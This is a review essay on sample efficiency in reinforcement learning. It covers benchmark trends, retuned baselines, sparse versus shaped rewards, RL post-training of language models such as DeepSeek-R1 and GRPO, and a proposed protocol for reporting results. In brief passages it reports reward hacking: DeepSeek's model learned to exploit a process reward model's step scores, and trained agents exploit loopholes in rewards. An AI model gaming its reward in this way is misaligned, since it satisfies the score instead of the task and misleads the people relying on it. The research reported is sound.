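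The study's main weakness is that the trend may partly reflect a change in what researchers tuned for. Early researchers could generate simulated frames easily, so they had little reason to save samples and tuned their algorithms for the final score. If later researchers tuned for sample efficiency, some of the measured improvement comes from that change, and Dorner could not retune the old algorithms to check. DQN's published curves also fell short of its reported scores, which may make later progress look larger. For the simulated robots, many papers don't specify which version of the benchmark they used, so the task may not have been exactly the same across papers.

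Dorner also warns against extrapolating. On one image-based walking task, the trend implied that a single sample would be enough within six and a half years.

### An old algorithm with new settings

The case of SimPLe shows how much tuning for learning speed can matter. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced this algorithm, which learns a model of a game and trains its policy inside that model. With 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play, SimPLe beat Rainbow on 20 of 26 games. Learning a model seemed to have produced a large gain.

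But Rainbow's designers had chosen its settings for 50 million steps. The SimPLe researchers retuned it by trying two or three values for each of three settings, but only on Pong and with a million steps. With the values they kept, the agent starts learning after 20,000 steps, which is 2% of a million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run.

In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) then gave Rainbow settings better suited to a short run. Kielak (2020) did the same in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*. The main change in both papers was to update the network more often, using samples Rainbow already keeps in memory.

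| | Rainbow in the SimPLe paper | van Hasselt and colleagues | Kielak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates per step | 0.25 | 1 | 8 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| Updates in 100,000 steps | about 20,000 | about 98,000 | about 640,000 |
| Games on which Rainbow beat SimPLe | 6 of 26 | 17 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

The version by van Hasselt and colleagues matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. Kielak's version finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks.

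Kielak argued that SimPLe's advantage came from extra updates rather than from its model. The model can only reproduce information from the real samples, but it gives the agent many more chances to train on that information. A second comparison supports this. An algorithm called EBU had beaten DQN on 20 of 25 games, but won only 14 when Kielak let DQN update at every step. But extra updates are not the whole explanation. Van Hasselt and colleagues' agent won more games than Kielak's with far fewer updates, perhaps because each update looked 20 steps ahead instead of 3.

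Retuning Rainbow did save samples. Dorner estimates that it made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient when samples are scarce. But researchers could have chosen these settings when Rainbow first appeared in 2017, so a trend line that dates the gain to 2019 partly reflects when people started to care about short runs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The test with 26 games and 100,000 steps is now a standard benchmark called Atari 100K. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares several agents that learn a model of the game, with random play at 0% and human players at 100%:

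| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Points in Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 125% | 49% | 0 |
| STORM (2023) | 126.7% | 58.4% | 0 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 146% | 37% | 33 |
| OC-STORM (2025) | 134.8% | 43.8% | 0 |
| DreamerV3 with HarmonyDream | 136.5% | 67.1% | 0 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 156.6% | 71.3% | 6.4 |

Each step covers four frames, so these agents trained on 400,000 frames per game. Irpan estimated in 2018 that Rainbow needed 18 million frames, 45 times as many, to reach a median of 100%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Rainbow's median covered 57 games and the smaller set leaves out games that need advanced exploration. Still, a median of 71% after two hours of play is far better than any result available to Irpan in 2018.

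The ranking depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. DIAMOND has the lowest median in the table but the second-highest mean, because very high scores on a few games raise its mean.

Agents that don't learn a model of the game have improved too. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) builds on BBF, a 2023 algorithm with a large network, frequent updates and periodic resets of part of that network. Averaged over the middle half of the results, with 1 as human level, BBF scored 0.84, and a group of five BBF networks that average their estimates scored 0.96. A single network widened to about the same total size as the group scored only 0.72. The gain over BBF is modest, since the group beat it on only 15 of the 26 games.

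Even on this benchmark, agents don't necessarily train on the same signal. For example, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) clips Atari rewards as DQN did. It also leaves out sticky actions. *JEDI* (2026) points out that all the benchmark's tasks are deterministic.

The human reference scores also vary between papers. Kielak lists a human score of 4.3 for Boxing, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 12.1. SimPLe's score of 7.8 on that game is about 188% of human performance with Kielak's reference scores and 64% with the other paper's.

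*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains over recent competitors on simulated robots. Its algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements, generates imagined samples from it, and gives less weight to samples for which the model's predictions are uncertain. On a humanoid running task, it improved sample efficiency by more than 50% over the strongest competitor. It solved 8 of 14 HumanoidBench tasks, compared with 5 for SimbaV2 and 4 for BRO.

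No algorithm leads on every task. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compares five algorithms on HumanoidBench after a million steps. Its own algorithm, DR.Q, came first on two sitting tasks, with returns of 843 and 931. On the simpler of two balancing tasks, it reached 205, while SimbaV2 reached 723. These returns use the benchmark's own rewards, which can be high even when the humanoid moves in an unusable way, as the earlier ratings of walking and crawling showed.

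### Fewer samples, less time or less computation

An algorithm can need fewer samples and still take longer to train. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that their group of five networks used about 8 times as much computing time as BBF, and the widened network about 14 times as much. A gain of 0.12 doesn't justify eight times the computing time on an Atari game, where samples are very easy to collect, but it might on a physical robot that takes hours to collect the same number.

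Some of the best-known recent speedups reduce training time rather than the number of samples. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cut the training time for a walking humanoid from hours to minutes by running 1,024 simulations in parallel. Its algorithm makes two network updates for every 1,024 new samples, while Kielak's Rainbow made eight for every sample, about 4,000 times as many. Even if each simulation ran no faster than real time, ten minutes of training would produce as much experience as one real robot could collect in about a week.

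Atari shows the same difference over a longer period. According to Dorner, DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames in 2015, and MuZero took 12 hours to train on 20 billion in 2019. MuZero used 100 times as many frames but trained in about a nineteenth of the time.

Training can also be faster because the algorithm gets more information from the simulator. *∇Mimic* (2026) trains a humanoid to copy recorded movements using gradients from the simulator, which measure how a small change in each action would change the result. It reached a score of 0.82 in 20 minutes on one graphics card, while PPO on the same simulation engine had reached 0.70 after six hours. Even if the reward is the same, this speedup depends on a simulator that supplies gradients, which a physical robot does not.

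Papers can make such trade-offs visible by reporting computation alongside sample counts. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) reports 47 minutes of training per 100,000 decisions, compared with 45 for an earlier method, BMPC. Both methods also make one update per step, so extra computation is unlikely to explain any gain in sample efficiency.

### Rankings under common tuning

The Rainbow episode raises the question of how many other published rankings would hold if every algorithm received the same tuning. The largest test is *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), which trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and tried about 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset.

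All of these algorithms learn offline, from fixed recordings, so the study doesn't measure S or test exploration. But because every algorithm gets the same recorded samples and rewards, the study isolates the effect of tuning unusually well.

Full tuning raised the average score of six algorithms across 25 environments from 0.47, with the default settings of a popular software library, to 0.93, where 1 is the level of the policy that produced the data. Tuning also changed the ranking of the algorithms. IQL was behind BCQ with published settings but ahead of it after tuning.

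Most of the improvement on robot control and navigation tasks came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that stops after 30 trials may have found good settings for its own method but still lack a reliable comparison with other methods. Running the same settings with more random seeds does not solve this, because in 92% of cases scores varied more between settings than between seeds.

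The choice of tasks can also change which algorithm wins. Omi and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets from their 57 control datasets and compared the algorithms on each. The winner differed from the winner on the full set about 24% of the time with 12 datasets and about 15% of the time with 20. They also found, for each of three algorithms, a subset of 10 or 12 datasets on which it clearly came first.

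These percentages may not apply to online learning, where the agent collects its own samples. The problem could well be worse there, because settings also affect which samples the agent collects. An online study of this size would need much more computation, since every trial would need new samples.

### Do the gains carry over to sparse rewards?

Many benchmark rewards are fairly dense, so the gains might not help someone who has only a bare task reward.

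Some of the most sample-efficient algorithms plan with a learned model, and this planning can fail when the reward is far away. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using TD-MPC2 as an example. TD-MPC2 simulates many sequences of actions, predicts the return J of each, and keeps the best few. It then averages them with weights proportional to e^(κJ), where κ is a positive constant, so better sequences count for more. If no simulated sequence reaches the goal and the agent has not yet learned which states are promising, every J is about zero. The algorithm then averages randomly chosen sequences with equal weight. A more accurate model of the reward would not help, because the correct prediction is zero.

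Their remedy is to use the agent's own value estimates as a potential, deliberately biased towards optimism so that rare successes stand out. They report better results than leading competitors with sparse, partly sparse and dense rewards across more than 30 tasks. However, their training also uses demonstrations, so these results don't show what the algorithm can learn from a sparse reward alone.

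Scores on Freeway, in the last column of the Atari table, suggest that progress on sparse rewards has been uneven. The player scores only after crossing a whole road, and an agent moving at random will almost never do so within the benchmark's budget. Four of the six agents in the table scored nothing. *DyMoDreamer* describes a special exploration setting for this problem, but even with that aid its agent reached only 6.4 points. In *NASDAQ* (2026), the new algorithm averaged 13 points over five runs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 25. Kielak's retuned Rainbow had scored 25 in 2020. DIAMOND scored 33, so a newer agent can do well, but Freeway scores have not improved steadily as the median scores have.

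The most direct evidence comes from *SOMBRL* (2025), which started with a dense reward on a single task and gradually made it sparser. The model-based algorithm SIMFSVGD got worse as the reward became sparser and eventually failed completely. A version that deliberately explored where its model was uncertain overtook it, and also did better with the sparse reward on a physical robot. Exploration that matters little with a dense reward can therefore determine which algorithm does better with a sparse one.

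Offline comparisons also show that the reward can change the size or direction of an advantage:

- *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested three algorithms on recordings of a four-legged simulated robot. On one dataset with dense rewards, IQL scored 124, CQL 107 and Decision Transformer 90, which reversed the result with sparse rewards.
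- *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) compared its own algorithm with one called ReBRAC on two reaching tasks with sparse rewards. When ReBRAC trained on a dense reward instead, the gap between them became 3.6 times smaller.

Neither experiment measures how many samples an agent needs when it has to find the reward itself.

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) found that methods for learning many tasks at once helped on Meta-World, which has dense rewards, but only slightly on a parkour benchmark that the paper calls sparse. Reward density may not explain the difference, because the tasks also differ. The parkour benchmark rewards forward speed towards waypoints, so it can give feedback on most steps.

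Some results suggest that general improvements do carry over. Ali Taïga and colleagues added exploration bonuses to Rainbow and got higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge than the bonuses' original papers had reported, mainly because those papers used weaker versions of DQN. They also suggest that progress on the other hard games, where the bonuses hardly helped, may be due to better credit assignment, which lets an agent learn from fewer rare successes. In the DoorKey task described earlier, DreamerV3 also learned from a sparse reward that DQN had learned nothing from.

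Nobody seems to have measured an equivalent of Dorner's trend for sparse rewards. Doing so would mean taking leading algorithms from, say, 2018, 2022 and 2026, tuning each the same amount, and training them all on dense and sparse versions of the same tasks. If the newest algorithm needed a tenth as many samples as the oldest on both versions, the gains would carry over to sparse rewards. If it needed fewer samples only on the dense version, the algorithms would have improved only at using the guidance that the designer built into the reward.

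## Does the problem persist when the learner starts from a pretrained model?

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments began by acting more or less at random. Much recent work instead uses reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained model, such as a language model trained to predict text or a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Such a model can often learn from a sparse reward because it already succeeds some of the time.

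A language model that solves a maths problem in 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is still about 15%. An agent that presses buttons at random has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of opening the 20-choice lock in 16 episodes.

GRPO, a relative of PPO that many of these projects use, depends directly on this chance. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each answer an advantage:

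advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The pretrained model now contains the prior knowledge that a designer might once have put in the reward. A sample count for the reinforcement learning stage leaves out the pretraining, much as a learning curve for a shaped reward leaves out the search for that reward.

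### How often must the model already succeed?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce a particular film quote. Models received the sparse reward only for the complete quote, with a length penalty to stop them from earning it by rambling. Qwen2-7B, which initially succeeded about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the quote. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it.

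Those two models also differ in size, so Clay and colleagues changed the starting success rate directly by fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples). Models that had first practised the quote learned quickly from the sparse reward, while those that had first learned to avoid it failed.

Clay and colleagues report that shaping can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before, if the reward is dense enough. For the quote, they based the reward on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the output from the target. For a competition maths problem, they gave partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution. Both rewards require the designer to know the answer in advance, so the designer has to supply through the reward the knowledge that the starting model lacks.

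The starting success rate also doesn't fully predict how fast a model will learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo, a language model whose developers published copies, called checkpoints, from many points in its training. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

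### Simple rules in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known use of simple rewards on a language model comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the company DeepSeek. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a language model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on maths, programming and logic questions. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. One rewarded a correct final answer, checked for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program on test cases. The other rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

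With 16 answers per question, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward didn't specify how to reason, but the model's answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

Reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and an answer can run to thousands of tokens, so training used billions of samples. The starting model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of maths and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this text with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, so that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

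DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, consistently failed to improve on AIME. Size was probably not the only obstacle, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning. The standard version of that model, trained to follow instructions, scored 7.9%.

The final DeepSeek-R1 also started with several thousand worked examples and received a reward for the share of its words in the target language, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy. It encourages the kind of answer people want rather than guiding the model to a correct one, much like the penalties that keep a walking robot from damaging its motors.

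DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, a second network that scores intermediate steps of reasoning. Scoring steps is the closest equivalent to rewarding a robot arm for reaching and grasping a brick. The company abandoned the method for large-scale training because reasoning steps are hard to define and check, and because the language model learned to exploit the scores. These are good reasons to simply check the final answer instead, but they don't show how many samples accurate step scores would save.

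### Partial credit in paired runs

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a language model plans a trip using tools such as a flight search. A plan succeeds only if it passes every common-sense check, such as not inventing a hotel, and meets every constraint in the request, such as the budget.

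The dense reward is the share of checks that the plan passes, plus bonuses for passing all of them. The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses, and the sparse reward is 1 for complete success. The staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse during training. Even the dense reward comes only once, at the end, so although it gives partial credit for an imperfect plan, it doesn't show which step went wrong.

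| Reward | Success, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Partial credit seems to have made little difference in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They conclude that a sparse reward is not enough by itself, because it never came first. But it trailed the best reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points, while reinforcement learning with any of the rewards added at least 23 points. The test had 1,000 requests, so chance alone could easily put 4 points between two equally good models.

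The sparse reward probably did so well because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the models in all four conditions before reinforcement learning, using 1,198 successful attempts by a much stronger model. This raised the models' success rates from at most 0.1% to the figures in the first row. Training used eight attempts per request. If all requests were equally hard, a model with a 0.1% success rate would succeed at least once on fewer than 1% of them, and a model with a 19.7% rate would do so on about 83%. A comparison that started from the original models might have found a very large benefit from partial credit.

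The choice of training requests mattered much more than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, which is a kind of curriculum, but only 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. Wu and colleagues explain that successes on the hard requests were too rare to learn from.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could answer general-knowledge questions using a search tool. With the dense reward, the largest model's average score on seven such tests fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, which they attribute to overfitting to travel planning. But the score also fell to 38.7% with the sparse reward, and rose to 42.9% with the semi-sparse one, so the density of the reward can't be the whole explanation.

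A second comparison of dense and sparse rewards had different results for two models of similar size. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues removed two to eight paragraphs from a long document and trained a language model to put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the answer used each paragraph exactly once. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise.

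Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random order would almost never earn the sparse reward but would earn 0.125 on average from the dense one. With two paragraphs, a random order is right half the time. Xiao and colleagues started training with two and worked up to eight, so the model trained on the sparse reward also had a curriculum to help it.

Xiao and colleagues scored the trained models on RULER, a separate test of how well a model uses long texts. The two rewards led to similar scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but for Qwen2.5-7B-1M the sparse reward led to a much lower score than the other reward. They suspect that successes were so rare that training became unstable. If they are right, Qwen should have found the perfect order less often than LLaMA before training. Measuring this would help test their explanation.

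In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) started from π₀, a pretrained robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and then trained it with PPO. One version received only the sparse reward for success. The other also received a progress score between 0 and 1 after every five actions, from a vision-language model they had trained for this. They describe the results with the progress score as "competitive or improved", which suggests that the sparse reward was already adequate for at least some of the tasks.

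The difference looked larger on a physical robot. Adding the progress score raised the success rate from 60% to 80% for stacking cups and from 40% to 70% for putting a ball in a basket. But each rate comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes, which could easily be luck. Training used only about 20 attempts for the first task and 10 for the second, not counting the roughly 27,000 recorded attempts, successful and failed, that Fang and colleagues used to train the progress model.

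The physical robot's reward is also not potential-based. At each step, the robot lost 1 point and gained its progress score. An arm that hovered just short of success, at a score of 0.95, would therefore lose only 0.05 per step instead of the full point, which would greatly weaken its incentive to finish.

### Improvement from random rewards

A paired run can show that a model improves when it trains on a reward, but the improvement need not come from the information in that reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was right. Their most striking result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in maths. GRPO with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

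The comparison with the random condition suggests that only about 8 of the 29.1 points came from knowing which answers were right. Without that condition, a reader would credit the whole gain to the reward for correct answers.

This is puzzling because, with random rewards, a wrong answer is as likely as a right one to get a positive advantage, so the updates should roughly cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. If the limit on each update is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping removes any further incentive, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

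*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and cites the main evidence. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newly made set of calculation problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

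A third explanation is that random rewards are more likely to help a model that is already strong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such a model writes fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance, so random rewards do it less harm. The paper disputes the role of clipping and, as *Checking the Checkers* notes, found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Mao and colleagues' experiments with OLMo test these explanations on synthetic problems that the model is unlikely to have memorised. They trained three of its checkpoints with correct and with random rewards:

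| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly after a switch to more selective data | not given here | 26.8 points |

The average gain of 26.8 points comes mostly from four of eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This variation fits fairly well with the unstable training in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, although the two papers draw different conclusions. Memorised test problems cannot explain all of the gains, but random rewards do not produce them reliably.

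To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on, Mao and colleagues also trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the third explanation cannot account for the difference between them.

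In another test, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The training contained no problems and no information about correct answers, so the successful runs must have made better use of abilities the model already had. But picking out the best run requires the correct answers, so a single run with random rewards can't be expected to reach 68.5%.

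Other results limit how widely the finding applies. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse in the original experiments, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. It leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the logic tasks tested. Llama hardly ever reasoned in code on those tasks, so code reasoning cannot explain its gains. Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards can help a model trained on a narrow set of maths questions it already tends to get right, but with a broad mixture of prompts they make its output more random and damage its abilities.

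Some apparent gains may come from a weak baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from official or standardised scores for the same models. They argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. If the examples produce the same improvement, the model may have learned little more from training than how to present its answers.

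### When runs differ more than rewards

Luck in training can also make two rewards appear to differ. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given moment in a group conversation. One reward gave points for correct decisions, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured success with a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, although moments to speak were much rarer.

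The model scored 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training with the first reward and 0.549 after training with the second. Mendi and Bent repeated training with different random seeds and found that differences of this size were within the normal variation between runs, so they concluded that neither reward had meaningfully changed performance. A paper with only one run per reward might have reported that the bonus helped.

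They trace the lack of progress partly to GRPO. The model has only two possible decisions and often makes the same one in every attempt. If that decision is wrong, all the advantages are zero. A model can therefore succeed often and still get no learning signal from the cases it gets wrong. But increasing the usable training signal by an estimated five to ten times did not help.

Published gains can also disappear when someone else measures them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several models made by applying reinforcement learning to a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The reported gains for one of them, OpenRS, were 10 to 15% on maths tests, but its improvement was not statistically significant in the re-evaluation. Of these models, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

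Runs can vary very widely even when they all use the same correct reward. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, four runs from the final pretraining checkpoint finished between 61.5% and 90.5%. For any one model, success rates under the four TravelPlanner rewards differ by at most 6 points, and Wu and colleagues' table gives a single success rate for each reward. Training may vary less on that task, but even a fifth of Mao and colleagues' spread would be enough to change which reward came first.

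## How should results be reported with and without aids?

A fair report shows how much of a result comes from the algorithm and how much from aids such as reward shaping. Some of this information requires extra training runs, but researchers already have much of it and only need to report it.

### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers count the samples that two algorithms, A and B, each need to learn to stack bricks successfully in 80% of attempts. A's inventors found their shaped reward by training A on 40 candidate rewards for a million steps each.

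| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 1 million | 2 million |
| Bare task reward | 20 million | 5 million |
| Shaped reward, including the search for it | 41 million | 42 million |

If a paper reported only the first row, A would appear twice as sample-efficient as B. With the task reward alone, B is four times as sample-efficient as A. Shaping speeds up A 20-fold and B only 2.5-fold, so A's lead depends entirely on this shaping reward.

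A is the better choice for someone who already has the shaped reward. For a new task without one, the better choice is to train B on the bare reward, which takes 5 million samples in total. The last row adds the search for the shaped reward to B's total too, because B can't train on that reward until someone has found it.

If the shaped reward is reused across training runs, then from the eleventh run onward A has used fewer samples in total, including those used in the search, than B with the bare reward.

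### A protocol

Six rules would give readers what they need to make these comparisons:

1. Score every agent on the task metric.
2. Train each algorithm with and without each task-specific aid.
3. Publish the full reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the version of the environment.
4. Give every algorithm the same amount of tuning.
5. State how many samples the search for the reward used.
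6. Tune on some tasks and test on others.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar standard for rewards that change during training. The standard includes an unshaped baseline, comparable tuning budgets and scores on the task reward throughout training. The paper does not check how many existing studies meet it.

### Score the task itself

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and judged that 13 had clearly shaped their rewards. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes. Staying in lane usually goes with good driving, but a car may need to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. None of the eight shaped rewards that the reviewers studied in detail came with a separate statement of the reward for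 the task itself.

Knox and colleagues used nine reward functions to score two hypothetical trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher return, so a higher return under these functions doesn't necessarily mean better driving.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. In an invented example, staying parked earns 0, a crash earns −100 and a safe trip of 10 km earns 10. The reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash, or about 105 km including the half-trip that ends in the crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving in a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and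 one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, but the gap is so large that neither matters much.

These tests are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues recommend. The other six check for shaping without a guarantee, loopholes that trained agents exploit, outcomes that the reward leaves out, outcomes that it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

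Papers should still report the return on the shaped reward next to the task score, because the two together help explain a failure. An agent with a high return and a low task score has probably learned the wrong thing from a faulty reward, while one that is low on both has probably not learned much.

Researchers also need to measure the task score at the same point for every algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that an Atari algorithm called CURL appeared to beat a retuned Rainbow only because the two were scored differently. CURL's inventors had reported its best score during training rather than its final score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Rainbow the same way, it did far better than CURL.

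### Check the reward against people's preferences

Designers can test whether a reward describes the task before they train anything on it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a measure that compares the reward with a person's judgement. The person watches pairs of recorded attempts and picks the better one in each pair. The designer then calculates which attempt earns the higher return. The coefficient is

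(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y the pairs that only the person does. This is a version of Kendall's τ. With 15 pairs, no ties and 13 agreements, it is 11/15, or about 0.73.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's choice from each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

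This is a very small study. The group without the coefficient had a mean and a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one of the five rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more good reward would have doubled that group's average. The expert was also one of the researchers.

The practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. These changes used no samples, because the returns came from recorded attempts. Testing each change by training an agent would have taken dozens of runs.

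A high coefficient does not mean that an agent will learn quickly. Correct potential-based shaping does not change how attempts from the same starting state rank, so a very helpful potential and a useless one have the same coefficient, and the only way to tell them apart is to train agents with them.

### Remove the aids one at a time

With three aids, testing every combination takes eight sets of runs. A smaller design needs only five: one with all the aids, one with none, and three that each leave out one aid. The set with none matters because two aids can substitute for each other. If a curriculum and a shaped reward each solve the exploration problem, removing either one makes no difference, but removing both may stop the agent from learning.

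Each condition also needs its own tuning. When OpenAI trained its five-a-side Dota agent on wins alone, it had to lengthen the horizon from three minutes to an hour. If A's inventors in the example had tuned their settings only on the shaped reward, unsuitable settings might account for some of the 20 million samples A needed on the bare reward. The paired run would then make shaping look more beneficial than it is.

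If a paper claims that its method tolerates bad advice, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends another run with a deliberately misleading aid. Müller and Kudenko did this by replacing their vision-language model with a program that gave a fixed share of wrong answers.

The length of the runs can determine the result. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) notes that Atari experiments range from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the length. In the invented example, both algorithms would fail in unshaped runs of 4 million steps, and only B would succeed in runs of 10 million. A would succeed only in runs of more than 20 million. Researchers should therefore explain why they chose a length and publish the whole learning curve.

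### Publish the whole problem

Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers in detail, and for nine of them they had to ask the researchers for parts of the problem that the papers left out.

Naming a well-known benchmark doesn't fully specify the training problem. Castro points out that two popular software libraries for Atari end a training episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over, so researchers who use the default settings may train on different problems. Castro trained DQN both ways and found that this choice can greatly affect its score.

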